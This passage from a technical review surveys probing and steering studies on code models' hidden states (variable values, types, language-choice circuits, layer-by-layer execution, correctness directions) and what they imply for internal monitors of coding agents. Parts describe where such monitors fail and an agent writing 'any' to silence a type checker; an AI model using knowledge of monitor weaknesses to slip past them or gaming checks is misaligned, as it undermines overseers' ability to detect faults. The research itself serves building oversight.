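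The models handled removal more crudely. They marked the removed object itself, with little regard to which box it came from, and this made the object a less likely answer for every box. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict errors that the usual tests miss. When a text said to remove a hat from Box 0 but the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When two boxes contained the same kind of object and the text removed one, CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the other in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. Erasing the mark from the hidden states restored the missing object in roughly 60 to 75% of these failures, which is good evidence that the mark caused them.

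A model that used a similar shortcut on code could confuse two dictionaries when a program deletes a key from one of them, though the study did not test this.

### From toy programs to repositories

These experiments show what a Transformer can learn when training rewards tracking, but they provide much less evidence about an agent working in a repository with many files. Siems and colleagues point out that in their sessions the text shows every change to the state. Real code branches on random numbers or hidden settings and calls outside services, so a model often can't determine the next state from the text alone. An agent also may not have opened the file that changes a variable.

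In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found that probes on artificial Python programs often recovered a variable's correct value even when the model gave the wrong one. However, when they ran real solutions from two standard sets of Python exercises and probed four code models for a variable's final value, the probes did no better than guessing among the values already visible in the prompt. On the box task, probes recovered an object's original place in 54 to 87% of cases but its current place in at most 29%.

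The broad function of a variable is easier to detect than its value. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) labelled variables in 126,926 real source files by role, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value found so far. Linear probes distinguished variables with a given role from similar ones without it at an AUROC of about 0.91. When the researchers edited the code so that a variable lost its role, the probes' scores usually fell, but in 68 to 71% of cases they stayed above the threshold and the probes still assigned the old role. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would have the same problem.

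A simple agent also relied on outdated information. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), Qwen3-8B moved files, some of them locked, while a background process kept changing the locks. The process reported which file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked. When the last stated value was still correct, the model's answers about the locks had an AUROC of 0.99. After an odd number of changes, which made that value wrong, the AUROC fell to 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the model favoured the old value. Linear probes on its hidden states also dropped, from 0.83–0.97 to 0.47–0.69.

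Correct information about the state didn't guarantee a safe action either. Even with an accurate table of the locks placed just before its command, the model chose a locked file in 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file. The rate was 49% without the table and 6% when the model reasoned in writing first. Even when a probe correctly reads "locked", a monitor therefore can't assume that the agent will leave the file alone.

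*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* is the only study here of agents in full repositories, and it covers 22,714 runs on real software tasks. Its probes predicted whether the current program passes its tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and they predicted the results of later edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. These predictions are useful for a monitor, but the study did not probe for the values of variables. The agents read test output as they work, and some tasks are easier than others, so the probes may partly detect how well a run is going. The median run also contained only two edits in about 50 steps, so some of the accuracy at predicting later results may come from programs that hardly changed in between.

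## Intervention studies of variable types and language syntax

A variable's type, such as number or text, determines which operations make sense on it. The type usually stays the same while the value changes, so a model has less to keep track of. Types are also a common source of errors in generated code. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) cites a finding that failed type checks account for nearly 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript written by models. For a few properties, including types and the choice of programming language, researchers have probed the model's hidden states and also changed them to see whether its answer changes.

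### Gradual typing

Python and TypeScript (JavaScript with types added) are gradually typed, which means that programmers can annotate some variables with types and leave others bare. This TypeScript function has one annotation and lacks another:

```
function shout(text, times: number) {
  return text.toUpperCase().repeat(times);
}
```

A type checker looks for inconsistent types before the code runs. It rejects `shout("hi", "three")` because of the annotation `times: number`. But it accepts `shout(5, 2)` if the project allows missing annotations, and the program then crashes because numbers have no `toUpperCase` method.

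The function body shows that the missing annotation is `string`. The checker would also accept `any`, but because `any` allows every type, it would catch no mistakes. A good prediction therefore has to be precise as well as consistent with the code. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) notes that rule-based algorithms cannot yet make such predictions for full modern languages, and companies such as Airbnb and Dropbox spent years adding annotations by hand. Language models are good at the task, but a model might answer `string` only because variables called `text` usually hold strings.

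### Steering a model back to the right type

To find out whether models rely on such shortcuts, Lucchetti and Guha built pairs of programs for StarCoderBase, an open code model with versions of 1 and 7 billion parameters:

1. They took real Python and TypeScript files that pass a type checker and hid one annotation that the model could predict correctly.
2. They edited the file without changing what the program does, by renaming a variable, renaming a type or deleting another annotation.
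3. They kept editing until the model predicted the wrong type.
4. They saved the hidden states at the last token before the prediction, for both the original and the edited file.
5. At each layer, they subtracted the edited file's state from the original's and averaged the differences over as many as 2,000 pairs. This gave one steering vector per layer.
6. They added the vectors to the hidden states on edited files from other programs and checked whether the right type came back.

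StarCoderBase can fill gaps in code. The prompt contains the text before the gap, the text after it, and then a marker, after which the model generates the missing text. The model can therefore use the function's body even though attention reaches only earlier tokens.

Small edits sometimes caused errors. In a 70-line Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the model's answer from the correct type, `dict`, to `Repository`, a type it had made up.

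The table gives the results for the smaller model, which got every test case wrong before steering. Each figure is therefore the share of errors that steering corrected.

| Edit | Code tested | Vector from the same language | Vector from the other language | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | Python | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Renamed types | TypeScript | 75% | 77% | 11% |
| Deleted annotations | Python | 48% | 38% | 20% |
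| Deleted annotations | TypeScript | 41% | 36% | 31% |
| Renamed variables | Python | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| Renamed variables | TypeScript | 29% | 20% | 26% |
| All edits | Python | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| All edits | TypeScript | 51% | 34% | 11% |

Steering worked very well for renamed types but poorly for renamed variables, where it barely beat a random vector. The larger model did somewhat better on renamed variables, with 20% against 11% for Python and 26% against 9% for TypeScript. The results for renamed variables are the weakest part of the evidence, because guessing from variable names was the shortcut the researchers suspected.

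They also fine-tuned the smaller model on Python files with renamed types to estimate the best accuracy it could reach. Within one pass through the training data, the fine-tuned model matched the steered one. Steering looks impressive here because it doesn't change the model's weights, but the comparison used the edit and language on which steering did best, so the result is weak evidence about the other edits.

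The final version of the study, Lucchetti and Guha (2025), drops this comparison and extends the steering to five models from four families. Each test set had 100 tasks, and no type appeared more than four times. With all the edits combined, steering corrected 50 to 60% of the errors in TypeScript, depending on the model. It worked best in the later middle layers. Steering almost always helped more than putting two worked examples in the prompt.

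The type checker accepted some of the models' "errors". For example, a model might answer `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written the more specific `Config`. The more often this happened, the less steering helped (a correlation of −0.69 across 70 combinations of model, language and edit). Steering could often replace a type that broke the program, but it was worse at making a vague type precise.

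### Why the vectors transfer between languages

The same vector is used for every program, whichever type is missing. It helps the model answer `int` in one file and the name of a user-defined class in another, so it cannot simply contain the answer, and the model still has to get the type from the program. If a vector built only from TypeScript also helps in Python, the simplest explanation is that the model uses the same internal mechanism for types in both languages, and that the vector activates it. Lucchetti and Guha draw this conclusion.

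At least two other explanations are possible. The vector might carry information about the task, not types. The 2024 version suggests that the edits stop the model from recognising that it should predict a type. Python and TypeScript both put a variable's type after a colon, so a signal meaning "a type goes here" could work in both languages even if the model worked out types separately for each.

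The vector might also reflect how familiar the code is. Most of the models had seen the original files in training but had probably never seen code like the edited versions. The edits introduced the same kinds of odd names in both languages. Subtracting one set of hidden states from the other could therefore produce a vector that mainly cancels the effect of unfamiliar names, and such a vector would also transfer between the languages.

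The random vectors don't rule out either explanation, because they carry no signal about the task or familiarity. A better control would be a vector built from the same edits but for a different task, such as predicting a function's name. If that vector restored the types equally well, the case for a type mechanism would be much weaker.

### Later studies of types

Other studies support the idea that types are represented similarly across languages. Gorgone and Carcassi generated matching programs in Java, annotated Python and unannotated Python, with 90,000 examples of each. They randomised the names so that a probe could not use them. Each program defined two functions that took different types of input, and contained a call with the function's name partly hidden. At that point in the program, they used linear probes to identify the argument's type from eight options: text, true/false values,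 two kinds of number, and lists of each.

The probes were scored by selectivity, their margin over random labels, which could be at most 87.5 points. Probes trained only on unannotated Python scored 73 on Java in SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and 47 in CodeLlama-7B. Since the training examples contained no written types, the probes must have used something the models had derived from the code. Java also puts types before variable names and has quite different list syntax from Python, so a signal tied to Python's notation is unlikely to explain the Java scores.

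The models' hidden states contained information about the argument's type, but probes found little sign that the models had used it to choose a function. For unannotated Python, the probes could barely determine which of the two functions fitted the argument, with a selectivity of 12 out of a possible 50 in CodeLlama and 4 in SantaCoder. Gorgone and Carcassi did not intervene on the hidden states.

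In *Beyond Syntax* (2025), North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo looked for attention heads that link a variable's name to its declared type, such as the `int` in Java's `int x`. They found heads in LLaMa 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B that did this in every Python, Java and Go example. They then intervened by setting the output of those heads to zero, and tested probes they had trained on the intact models.

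A Python probe's accuracy on Python fell from 100% to 55% in LLaMa, 30% in GPT-J and 44% in Pythia. Java probes tested on Java still reached 85 to 98%, so at least for Java the models could get the same information in other ways. North and colleagues did not measure whether the models' own predictions changed, or what zeroing other heads would have done. They also didn't retrain the probes, which may have failed because the information had changed form. In their examples the type was written in the code, so the heads only had to copy it.

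More than one study now supports the claim that models represent types in similar ways across languages. The stronger claim, that such a representation determines which type the model writes, still depends mainly on Lucchetti and Guha.

Information that a probe can read may also be little use for steering. Vasson and colleagues studied the roles variables play in a program, such as adding up a total. They used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with a role, then deleted those features' directions from the model. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the role disappeared from the generated program in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Across three models, deleting these directions produced programs that lacked the role and passed their tests only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than deleting random directions did, a difference that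 could be due to chance. A type annotation is often a single word, while a variable's role depends on several lines working together, which may be why roles are harder to change without breaking the program.

### Circuits for choosing a language

A circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, that together produce a particular behaviour. If a small circuit controlled some aspect of an agent's code, a monitor could watch just those components. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, looked for circuits that produce code models' tendency to write Python when a prompt doesn't name a programming language.

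They studied ten open models: five base models from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families, and the versions of those five trained to follow instructions. The alternatives to Python were Rust, C# and PHP. The main set of prompts had 64 pairs of short functions, built from four templates. Each prompt ended with a comment naming a language, so the next token had to begin a function in that language. The researchers scored the model's preference at that point as

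Δ = P(tokens typical of the other language) − P(tokens typical of Python)

The tokens include `fn` for Rust and `def` for Python. In CodeLlama-7B, Δ was 0.82 after a Rust comment and −0.69 after a Python comment, a separation of 1.51 out of a possible 2.

The search for a circuit had four steps:

1. Replace the output of one component with its average over all the prompts, and measure how far Δ falls on the Rust prompt. This is called mean ablation. Repeat it for every component and rank them by the size of the drop.
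2. Keep the components at the top of the ranking. The number kept is the budget, and Kumar and colleagues tried 12 and 40.
3. Copy the outputs of these components from the Rust run into the Python run. Starting with the component that shifts Δ most on its own, add components until they account for 90% of the whole set's effect. These components form the circuit.
4. Compare the circuit's effect with that of 30 random sets of the same size.

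North and colleagues set a component's output to zero. Replacing the output with its average disturbs the network less, because later layers still receive roughly the kind of input they normally get.

Each setting in the table pairs one model with one alternative language. The last column uses 128 pairs of real functions from XLCoST, a collection of programs that are each written in several languages.

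| Result | Base models, budget 12 | Base models, budget 40 | Instruction-tuned models, budget 12 | Base models, real functions, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit beats random sets | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Patching reverses the preference | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Steering changes the most likely next token to the other language | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

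An earlier version of the study used a budget of 12 and concluded that the habit has no compact circuit in most models. With a budget of 40, the same method finds circuits in 6 of the 15 settings. Only CodeLlama-7B with Rust passed the test at both budgets, and its circuit, a single MLP block in layer 9, moved Δ by just 0.07.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with PHP is the clearest example. At a budget of 12, the circuit had almost no effect (−0.01), but at 40 the search found a circuit that moved Δ by 1.25, enough to turn a preference for Python into one for PHP. This circuit had only four components, which would have fit within the smaller budget, so some presumably ranked too low in the ablation step to be kept. Removing a component can have little effect, because others compensate for it, even if copying its output into another run has a large effect.

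A few circuits had a significant effect in the wrong direction. Copying C# outputs into a Python prompt made CodeLlama-7B even more likely to write Python. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the circuit search. In every such case, it found no small circuit and returned all the candidates, including late-layer components whose outputs did not fit the new context and disrupted the model.

The choice of prompts mattered even more than the budget. On the real functions, the separation fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01 in the same models. Those prompts ended wherever the function pair ended, and the model was rarely about to write a word that identifies a language, so there was almost no preference for the search to explain. On plain requests such as "Write a function that adds two numbers", the models still leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 settings, but much less strongly than on the hand-built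 prompts.

Steering succeeded in 9 of the 45 settings with hand-built prompts, but mostly at strengths that damaged the output. In Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, strong steering towards C# also put C# syntax into answers to unrelated prompts.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that no single component is essential, because many cues in a prompt identify the language. One of their tests offers little support for this. When they removed the steered components one at a time, the model still followed every explicit request for Rust, but it had also done so without any steering. Their other evidence is better. The circuits had no common structure across models, and most searches at the smaller budget found no circuit that beat random sets.

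Interventions on whole layers seem to work more reliably. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) steered three open code models with vectors built from pairs of languages or libraries. This substantially increased the use of the chosen language or library, often even when the prompt asked for the other one. A layer's hidden state combines the outputs of many components, so a vector at that level can capture a preference that is spread among them. Zeroing language-specific neurons tests whether a model can write a language at all rather than which language it prefers.

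### Types and circuits in a monitor

None of these studies built a monitor, so any implications for monitoring are inferred. Lucchetti and Guha's results suggest that a model can sometimes infer the correct type even when it writes a wrong one. A monitor could use a probe to read the type the model infers and flag any mismatch with the type the agent writes. This would add little where a type checker already finds the error. It could be more useful when an agent writes `any` to silence the checker, because the code then looks consistent and the inferred type might remain only in the hidden states.

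However, the model in that study produced the correct answers only after steering. Without steering, it may not have computed the correct type at all, and a probe would then find no mismatch. Gorgone and Carcassi provide some evidence of this problem. When they gave variables names that contradicted their types, the selectivity of probes for unannotated Python fell from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. A misleading name can therefore cause errors in both the probe and the model.

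Researchers could test this directly by running a probe on Lucchetti and Guha's edited files, without steering, and counting how often it identifies the correct type while the model writes a wrong one. Even a reliable mismatch would not reveal the agent's purpose, because programmers also use `any` for legitimate reasons, such as handling data from an outside service.

A monitor that reads a few named components would also be sensitive to the budget, which can determine whether a developer finds any components to monitor, as it did for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and PHP. Reading a layer's whole hidden state avoids that problem, but a detector trained on short, tidy functions could still lose its signal in a real repository, much as the preference for Python nearly vanished on real functions. Before relying on such a detector, a developer should repeat the selection with several budgets and sets of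 prompts, and test each version on code that the agent wrote during real tasks.

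## Layer-by-layer studies of loops, conditionals and function calls

A variable's value, unlike its type, depends on which lines run and how often. Loops repeat lines, conditionals skip them, and function calls jump to another part of the program and back. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traced the answers to short programs with these structures through the layers of 16 open models. At every layer, it tested whether a probe could recover the answer and whether the model's remaining layers could.

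### Two tests of one hidden state

The researchers generated 24,300 Python programs, 4,050 in each of six families:

- Value-tracking programs pass a value through functions or containers without changing it.
- Computing programs do two to four steps of arithmetic.
- Conditional programs use `if` to choose between branches.
- Function-call programs compute something inside each of one to three nested calls.
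- Loop programs update one or two variables two to four times.
- Unrolled programs make the same updates as the loop programs, but with a separate line for each one.

Every answer is a single digit. Each prompt ends with an unfinished comment about a variable's value, so the model has to give the digit as its next token, without any written working. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers.

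For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on other programs. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token and picks one of the ten digits or "none of these". If it picks the correct digit, the answer is available at that layer.

In the other test, the researchers copy the same hidden state into a second run of the model, whose prompt contains the unfinished comment but not the program, and then run the remaining layers. Given this prompt alone, the model already favours some digits, especially 1, so they subtract the scores it gives without the copied state. They count the answer as ready at a layer if the probe is right there and the remaining layers favour the correct digit after the subtraction.

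In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answers became ready an average of 10.7 layers after they became available, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Chen and colleagues call this gap "brewing". Across the 16 models, it ranged from 24 to 42% of model depth.

The definitions guarantee part of this result. An answer counts as ready only if the probe is also right, so it can never be ready before it is available. A more informative figure is 74.2%, the share of programs in which the probe was right at least as early as the copying test. Lucky guesses at single layers don't explain the gap. When the researchers required correct results at three layers in a row, the average gap was still about 10 layers, although a quarter of the ready answers no longer qualified.

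It is less clear what the probe detects in the early layers. In value-tracking programs, it first succeeded after an average of only 10% of the layers. The answer to such a program appears in its text, so the probe may have detected that digit before the model had identified it as the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes had the same problem on real Python code.

### One program through the layers

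This function-call program has two nested calls:

```
def check(x):
    if x > 5:
        return x + 1
    return x - 2

def relay(y):
    return check(y) + 1

result = relay(6)
```

Since 6 is greater than 5, `check` returns 7. Then `relay` adds 1, so the answer is 8, a digit that appears nowhere in the program. Across the 16 models, answers to function-call programs became available after 18.5% of the layers and ready after 48.4%, on average. In a 28-layer model with these timings, a successful run would go as follows:

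1. In the first few layers, neither test gives 8.
2. Around layer 5, the probe picks 8. When the researchers copy the state into the prompt without the program, the remaining layers still favour another digit.
3. Around layer 14, the remaining layers also produce 8 from the copied state.
4. The later layers keep 8 ahead of the other digits, and the model writes it.

Chen and colleagues call this run resolved. If the answer becomes ready but the model writes something else, the run is overprocessed. A run that never reaches step 3 is misresolved if the copying test settles on a wrong digit in the last quarter of the layers, with an average probability of at least 0.5, and unresolved if no digit reaches that level.

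The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It leaves out the programs for which the probe never found the answer, which make up at most 5.9% of the programs in any family.

| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Conditional | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
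| Unrolled | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |
| Function call | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Computing | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |

Models still gave the right answer in 1,460 of the 8,255 runs (17.7%) where that answer never became ready, compared with 10% for random guessing. The copying test removes the program, but in a normal run the later layers can still use it. "Not ready" therefore means that the hidden state at the last token isn't enough on its own to produce the right answer.

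To check the copying test, the researchers also left the prompt intact and blocked attention from the comment to the code after a given layer. The two methods gave almost the same accuracy curves, with a correlation of 0.978. But blocking attention also cuts off access to the program, so this check can't measure how much the model normally relies on attending back to the code.

### More arithmetic and deeper calls

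When the arithmetic in computing programs increased from two steps to four, the share of resolved runs fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, and the share of overprocessed runs rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. The answer still became available at about the same depth, but later layers often replaced it after it had become ready.

Nested function calls had a larger negative effect. Going from one call to three cut resolved runs from 61.1% to 2.5% and raised unresolved runs from 19.1% to 57.4%. The share of runs in which the answer ever became ready fell from about 79% to 40%. Chen and colleagues conclude that runs with nested calls fail mainly before the answer is ready.

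By their own numbers, the losses afterwards seem to have been at least as severe. With one call, the model wrote about 77% of the answers that had become ready (61.1 out of 79). With three calls, it wrote about 6% of them (2.5 out of 40). Some of those answers may have counted as ready because of a chance match at one layer, which would make the later losses look worse than they were.

Questions that combine two facts cause similar trouble. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", a model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models do this in sequence, with the second step in later layers. In the same study, copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones gave the model more layers to work with. With the best choice of layers, this could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers.

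The obvious explanation is that the model identified Lennon in too late a layer to look up his wife. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues instead that the early layers recalled the second fact too weakly, and that the copied state strengthened it. Either explanation could apply to nested calls. If the inner call's result arrives too late, a deeper model should help, but if the early layers produce only a weak signal, adding layers at the end may not.

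### Loops and the same updates written out

In earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues, unrolling loops reduced models' accuracy the most among several edits that don't change what a program does, even though unrolled code has no loop iterations to count.

In the matched programs, a loop and its unrolled version start from the same values, make the same updates, such as `a, b = b, a + 1`, and return the same answer. The answer became available at a similar depth in both, but became ready less often in the unrolled version. This difference was largest when each update changed two variables.

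The researchers examined 107 of these two-variable pairs in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The hidden states for the loop and unrolled versions stayed close until layer 21. After that, the correct digit's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, became increasingly higher in the loop version than in the unrolled one, with a gap of 2.76 by layer 26. Most of this advantage came from the MLP blocks, while attention reduced it.

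To test this, they took 70 pairs in which the unrolled version had given a wrong answer and copied the outputs of single components from the loop run into the unrolled run.

| Copied output | Logit gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks in layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP block in layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention block in layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| MLP block in layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

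Closing most of the gap corrected few answers, because a wrong digit usually still scored higher than the right one. In the last row, an unrelated program's MLP output closed about half as much of the gap as the matching program's, so part of the effect was not specific to the loop. The late MLP blocks contribute to the loop's advantage but explain only a small share of the wrong answers.

When later layers replaced a correct digit with a wrong one, the cause was usually attention in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and MLP blocks in the Llama and DeepSeek-Coder models.

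### Recoverable and used information

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, an answer can be available but never become ready. To test whether such information could have helped, Chen and colleagues put earlier hidden states back into failed runs.

For overprocessed runs, they blended 30% of the first ready state into the state two layers later. This corrected an average of 47.8% of the answers across the six families, but it also spoiled 4 to 40% of the previously correct runs, depending on the family. For unresolved runs, they blended the first available state into a layer near the end, which corrected 22 to 38% of the answers and spoiled at most 16% of the correct runs. At least some failed runs therefore contained information that could have produced the right answer, but restoring it did not correct most unresolved runs. Blending in an unrelated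 state would have been a useful further control.

A model can give a wrong answer while still holding the information needed for the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong. The paper describes this information as present but not used.

Ravulapalli and Chadha use a small example to show why this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the right answer is either A or B, and the model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, because 0 is the higher score, yet B's score reveals the right answer every time. A probe on the hidden state would be right on all of the model's errors, even though the information was still present in the output scores.

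In practice, a probe may do no better than the model's own output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes recovered values that the models got wrong in artificial Python programs, but on those programs no probe outperformed the output scores in any of the six models. Anyone who proposes an internal monitor should compare it with output scores, which are much easier to collect than hidden states.

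Interventions show more clearly what a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements wrongly, and studied a probe for truth. They ranked sparse autoencoder features in two ways, by how closely each matched the probe's direction and by how strongly each affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

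The researchers then deleted features from the model. Deleting features that ranked high in both rankings changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. In this model, much of what the probe relied on had little influence on the answer. The task did not involve code, but the method would also work on a probe for unsafe code.

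### Which line runs next, and with what values

Models resolved conditional programs about twice as often as computing or function-call programs, which suggests that choosing a branch is easier for them than computing a value. But the answer to a conditional program usually appears in the code, as in `return 7`, so the model only has to pick the right digit, not calculate it.

In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) separated the two abilities more directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a Python function and its current state, and had it predict the state after the next line. They scored its predictions of which line would run next separately from its predictions of the variables' values. They also trained versions of the model on more than 1.5 million recorded executions.

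| Llama 3.1 8B | Next line correct | Variable values correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one line ahead | 53.8% | 26.9% |
| Trained, one line ahead | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Trained, one to ten lines ahead | 95.1% | 66.8% |

Training almost closed the gap for a single line, but it reopened when the model had to skip lines. The model can usually get the next line right by choosing the one below, but it has no similar default for values, and each skipped line adds another calculation it has to do internally.

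The order reversed when the untrained model worked on bytecode, the simpler instructions into which Python translates each line. It got 80.4% of variable values right and 74.1% of next instructions. Most instructions leave the variables alone and work on a temporary store called the stack, which was now the difficult part. The model predicted the stack correctly only 5.8% of the time.

These tests examined what the model wrote, not its hidden states. They don't contradict the probing studies in which control flow was the weakest signal, because a control-flow graph contains every line that could run next, while the model in these tests had to identify only the line that does.

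Reasoning models also made fewer mistakes about control flow than about values. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examines the written reasoning of four such models as they predicted the output of 427 programs. For the harder contest problems with extreme inputs, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues attributed 343 failures to computation errors, such as wrong arithmetic, and 46 to control flow. These are counts, not error rates, and most programs contain more calculations than branches.

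### Programs with longer answers and written working

Chen and colleagues kept their programs short and their answers to one digit so that they could compare layers and models. They also tried 200 programs with two-digit answers, where the gap between available and ready remained, but a wrong first digit disrupted the second. In real code, an answer can run to hundreds of tokens, each of which affects the next.

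A larger difference is that their models had to answer immediately, while coding agents can usually reason in writing first. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, measured how much this matters. They used 400 cases, mostly contest programs, and did not let the models run code. For each case, the models predicted the final output of a short run and a long one, and the variables' values partway through a loop and just after it.

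| GPT-5.6 Sol | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| Minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

With minimal reasoning, even a frontier model rarely identified the state of a loop correctly. The layer-by-layer results therefore probably describe a real weakness, but models can largely overcome it on short programs by writing out their steps.

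Writing out intermediate results also helps with nested functions. *CWM* (2025) introduced a Meta model trained on execution traces, which can write out the program's state after every line. *Debugging code world models* tested this model on functions nested five deep, and it got all 70 programs right when they handled numbers, lists and other non-text data. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had to answer immediately, resolved only 2.5% of programs with three nested calls. The models and programs differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model that writes down each result doesn't have to carry it through its layers. The trace-trained model got only 25% of text-handling programs right at five levels of nesting, probably because the same characters can split into different tokens depending on their neighbours.

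An internal monitor may therefore have to look for part of the program state in the hidden states of the reasoning tokens rather than those of the code tokens, or in the reasoning text itself.

### Using such a probe in a monitor

A monitor would also lack the correct answer, which Chen and colleagues used to find the first layer at which the probe was right. Without it, the monitor would have only a series of digits from different layers, with no way to tell which is correct. Choosing one layer in advance lowers accuracy. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe at the best single layer was right for 95.7% of value-tracking programs, but only 72.2% of function-call programs.

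The researchers did build a score that works without the answer. Over the last quarter of the layers, it combines three averages:

score = (1 − h) × (1 − δ) × a

Here h is the uncertainty of the copying test, δ is how far its probabilities differ from the probe's, and a is the share of layers at which both pick the same digit. A high score means that both tests give the same answer with high confidence. The score separated resolved runs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.850. This is promising, but computing the score requires a trained probe, an extra partial run of the model for each layer and a short list of possible answers. The researchers compared it with versions that used only one of the two tests, but a comparison with the model's ordinary confidence in its output would be more important.

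A probe also needs retraining when the model changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe on a base model and applied it unchanged as the model went through further training on coding tasks. The probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. The accuracy of probes retrained at each stage fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the loss came from using an outdated probe.

Which layer a monitor should read depends on its purpose. In the 35.6% of computing runs that were overprocessed, a probe in the middle layers could have found the right answer even though the model later wrote a wrong one. The probe would therefore be a poor predictor of the agent's output in these runs, but a monitor could use it to raise an alarm when its answer differs from the output.

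The gap matters most for judging an agent's intent. If a probe detects an unchecked array index while the agent is writing the code that uses it, someone can add the check. But the detection is not evidence that the agent left the check out on purpose, since the information the probe picked up may never have influenced what the agent wrote.

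## Internal signals of incorrect and vulnerable code

A program can parse, pass a type checker and still do the wrong thing. To find out whether a model's hidden states reflect such flaws, researchers often compare a version of a program that passes its tests with one that fails them, or a version that has a particular security weakness with one that doesn't. Because both versions address the same task, a detector can't succeed just by learning which tasks are hard. But the versions often differ in other ways too, and the detector may pick up one of those differences instead of the flaw.

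### A direction for correctness

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a single direction in a model's internal representations that separates correct code from incorrect code. In one of their examples, the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and an incorrect program goes through the odd positions instead. CodeLlama-7B assigned this program a higher probability than the correct one, and asking the model for its confidence in each did not favour the correct one either.

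They built the direction in five steps:

1. Pair a benchmark's own solution to a task with a language model's attempt that failed the tests.
2. Put each program in a prompt with the task description, without saying whether it is correct, and save the hidden state at the last token in every layer.
3. Subtract one program's state from the other's.
4. Find the line along which these differences vary most, a method called principal component analysis (PCA), and orient it so that correct programs tend to score higher.
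5. Keep the layer that works best on a separate set of pairs.

The researchers used scores along this direction only to compare candidate programs for the same task, because a single score isn't enough to classify a program as correct or incorrect.

Each task in their test had four candidate programs, one correct and three that had failed. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and BigCodeBench, a harder set whose tasks call outside libraries. In four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, directions built from other tasks in the same benchmark picked the correct program 50 to 56% of the time on BigCodeBench and 41 to 61% on HumanEval, compared with 25% for guessing. Choosing by the models' stated confidence was right at most 41% of the time. Choosing the program the model assigned the highest probability was right only 5 to 6% of the time on BigCodeBench.

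Oddly, that last figure is far below chance. The correct candidate was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models had written all the wrong ones. A likely explanation is that the models assigned higher probability to other models' code than to the reference solutions. If so, the direction may partly detect who wrote the code.

A second experiment by Ribeiro and Devanbu removes this difference. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the direction ranked them. The table compares the two experiments on BigCodeBench, using directions built from BigCodeBench pairs. The last two columns give the share of tasks for which the chosen program was correct.

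| Model | Correct one of four | Own programs, random choice | Own programs, direction's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
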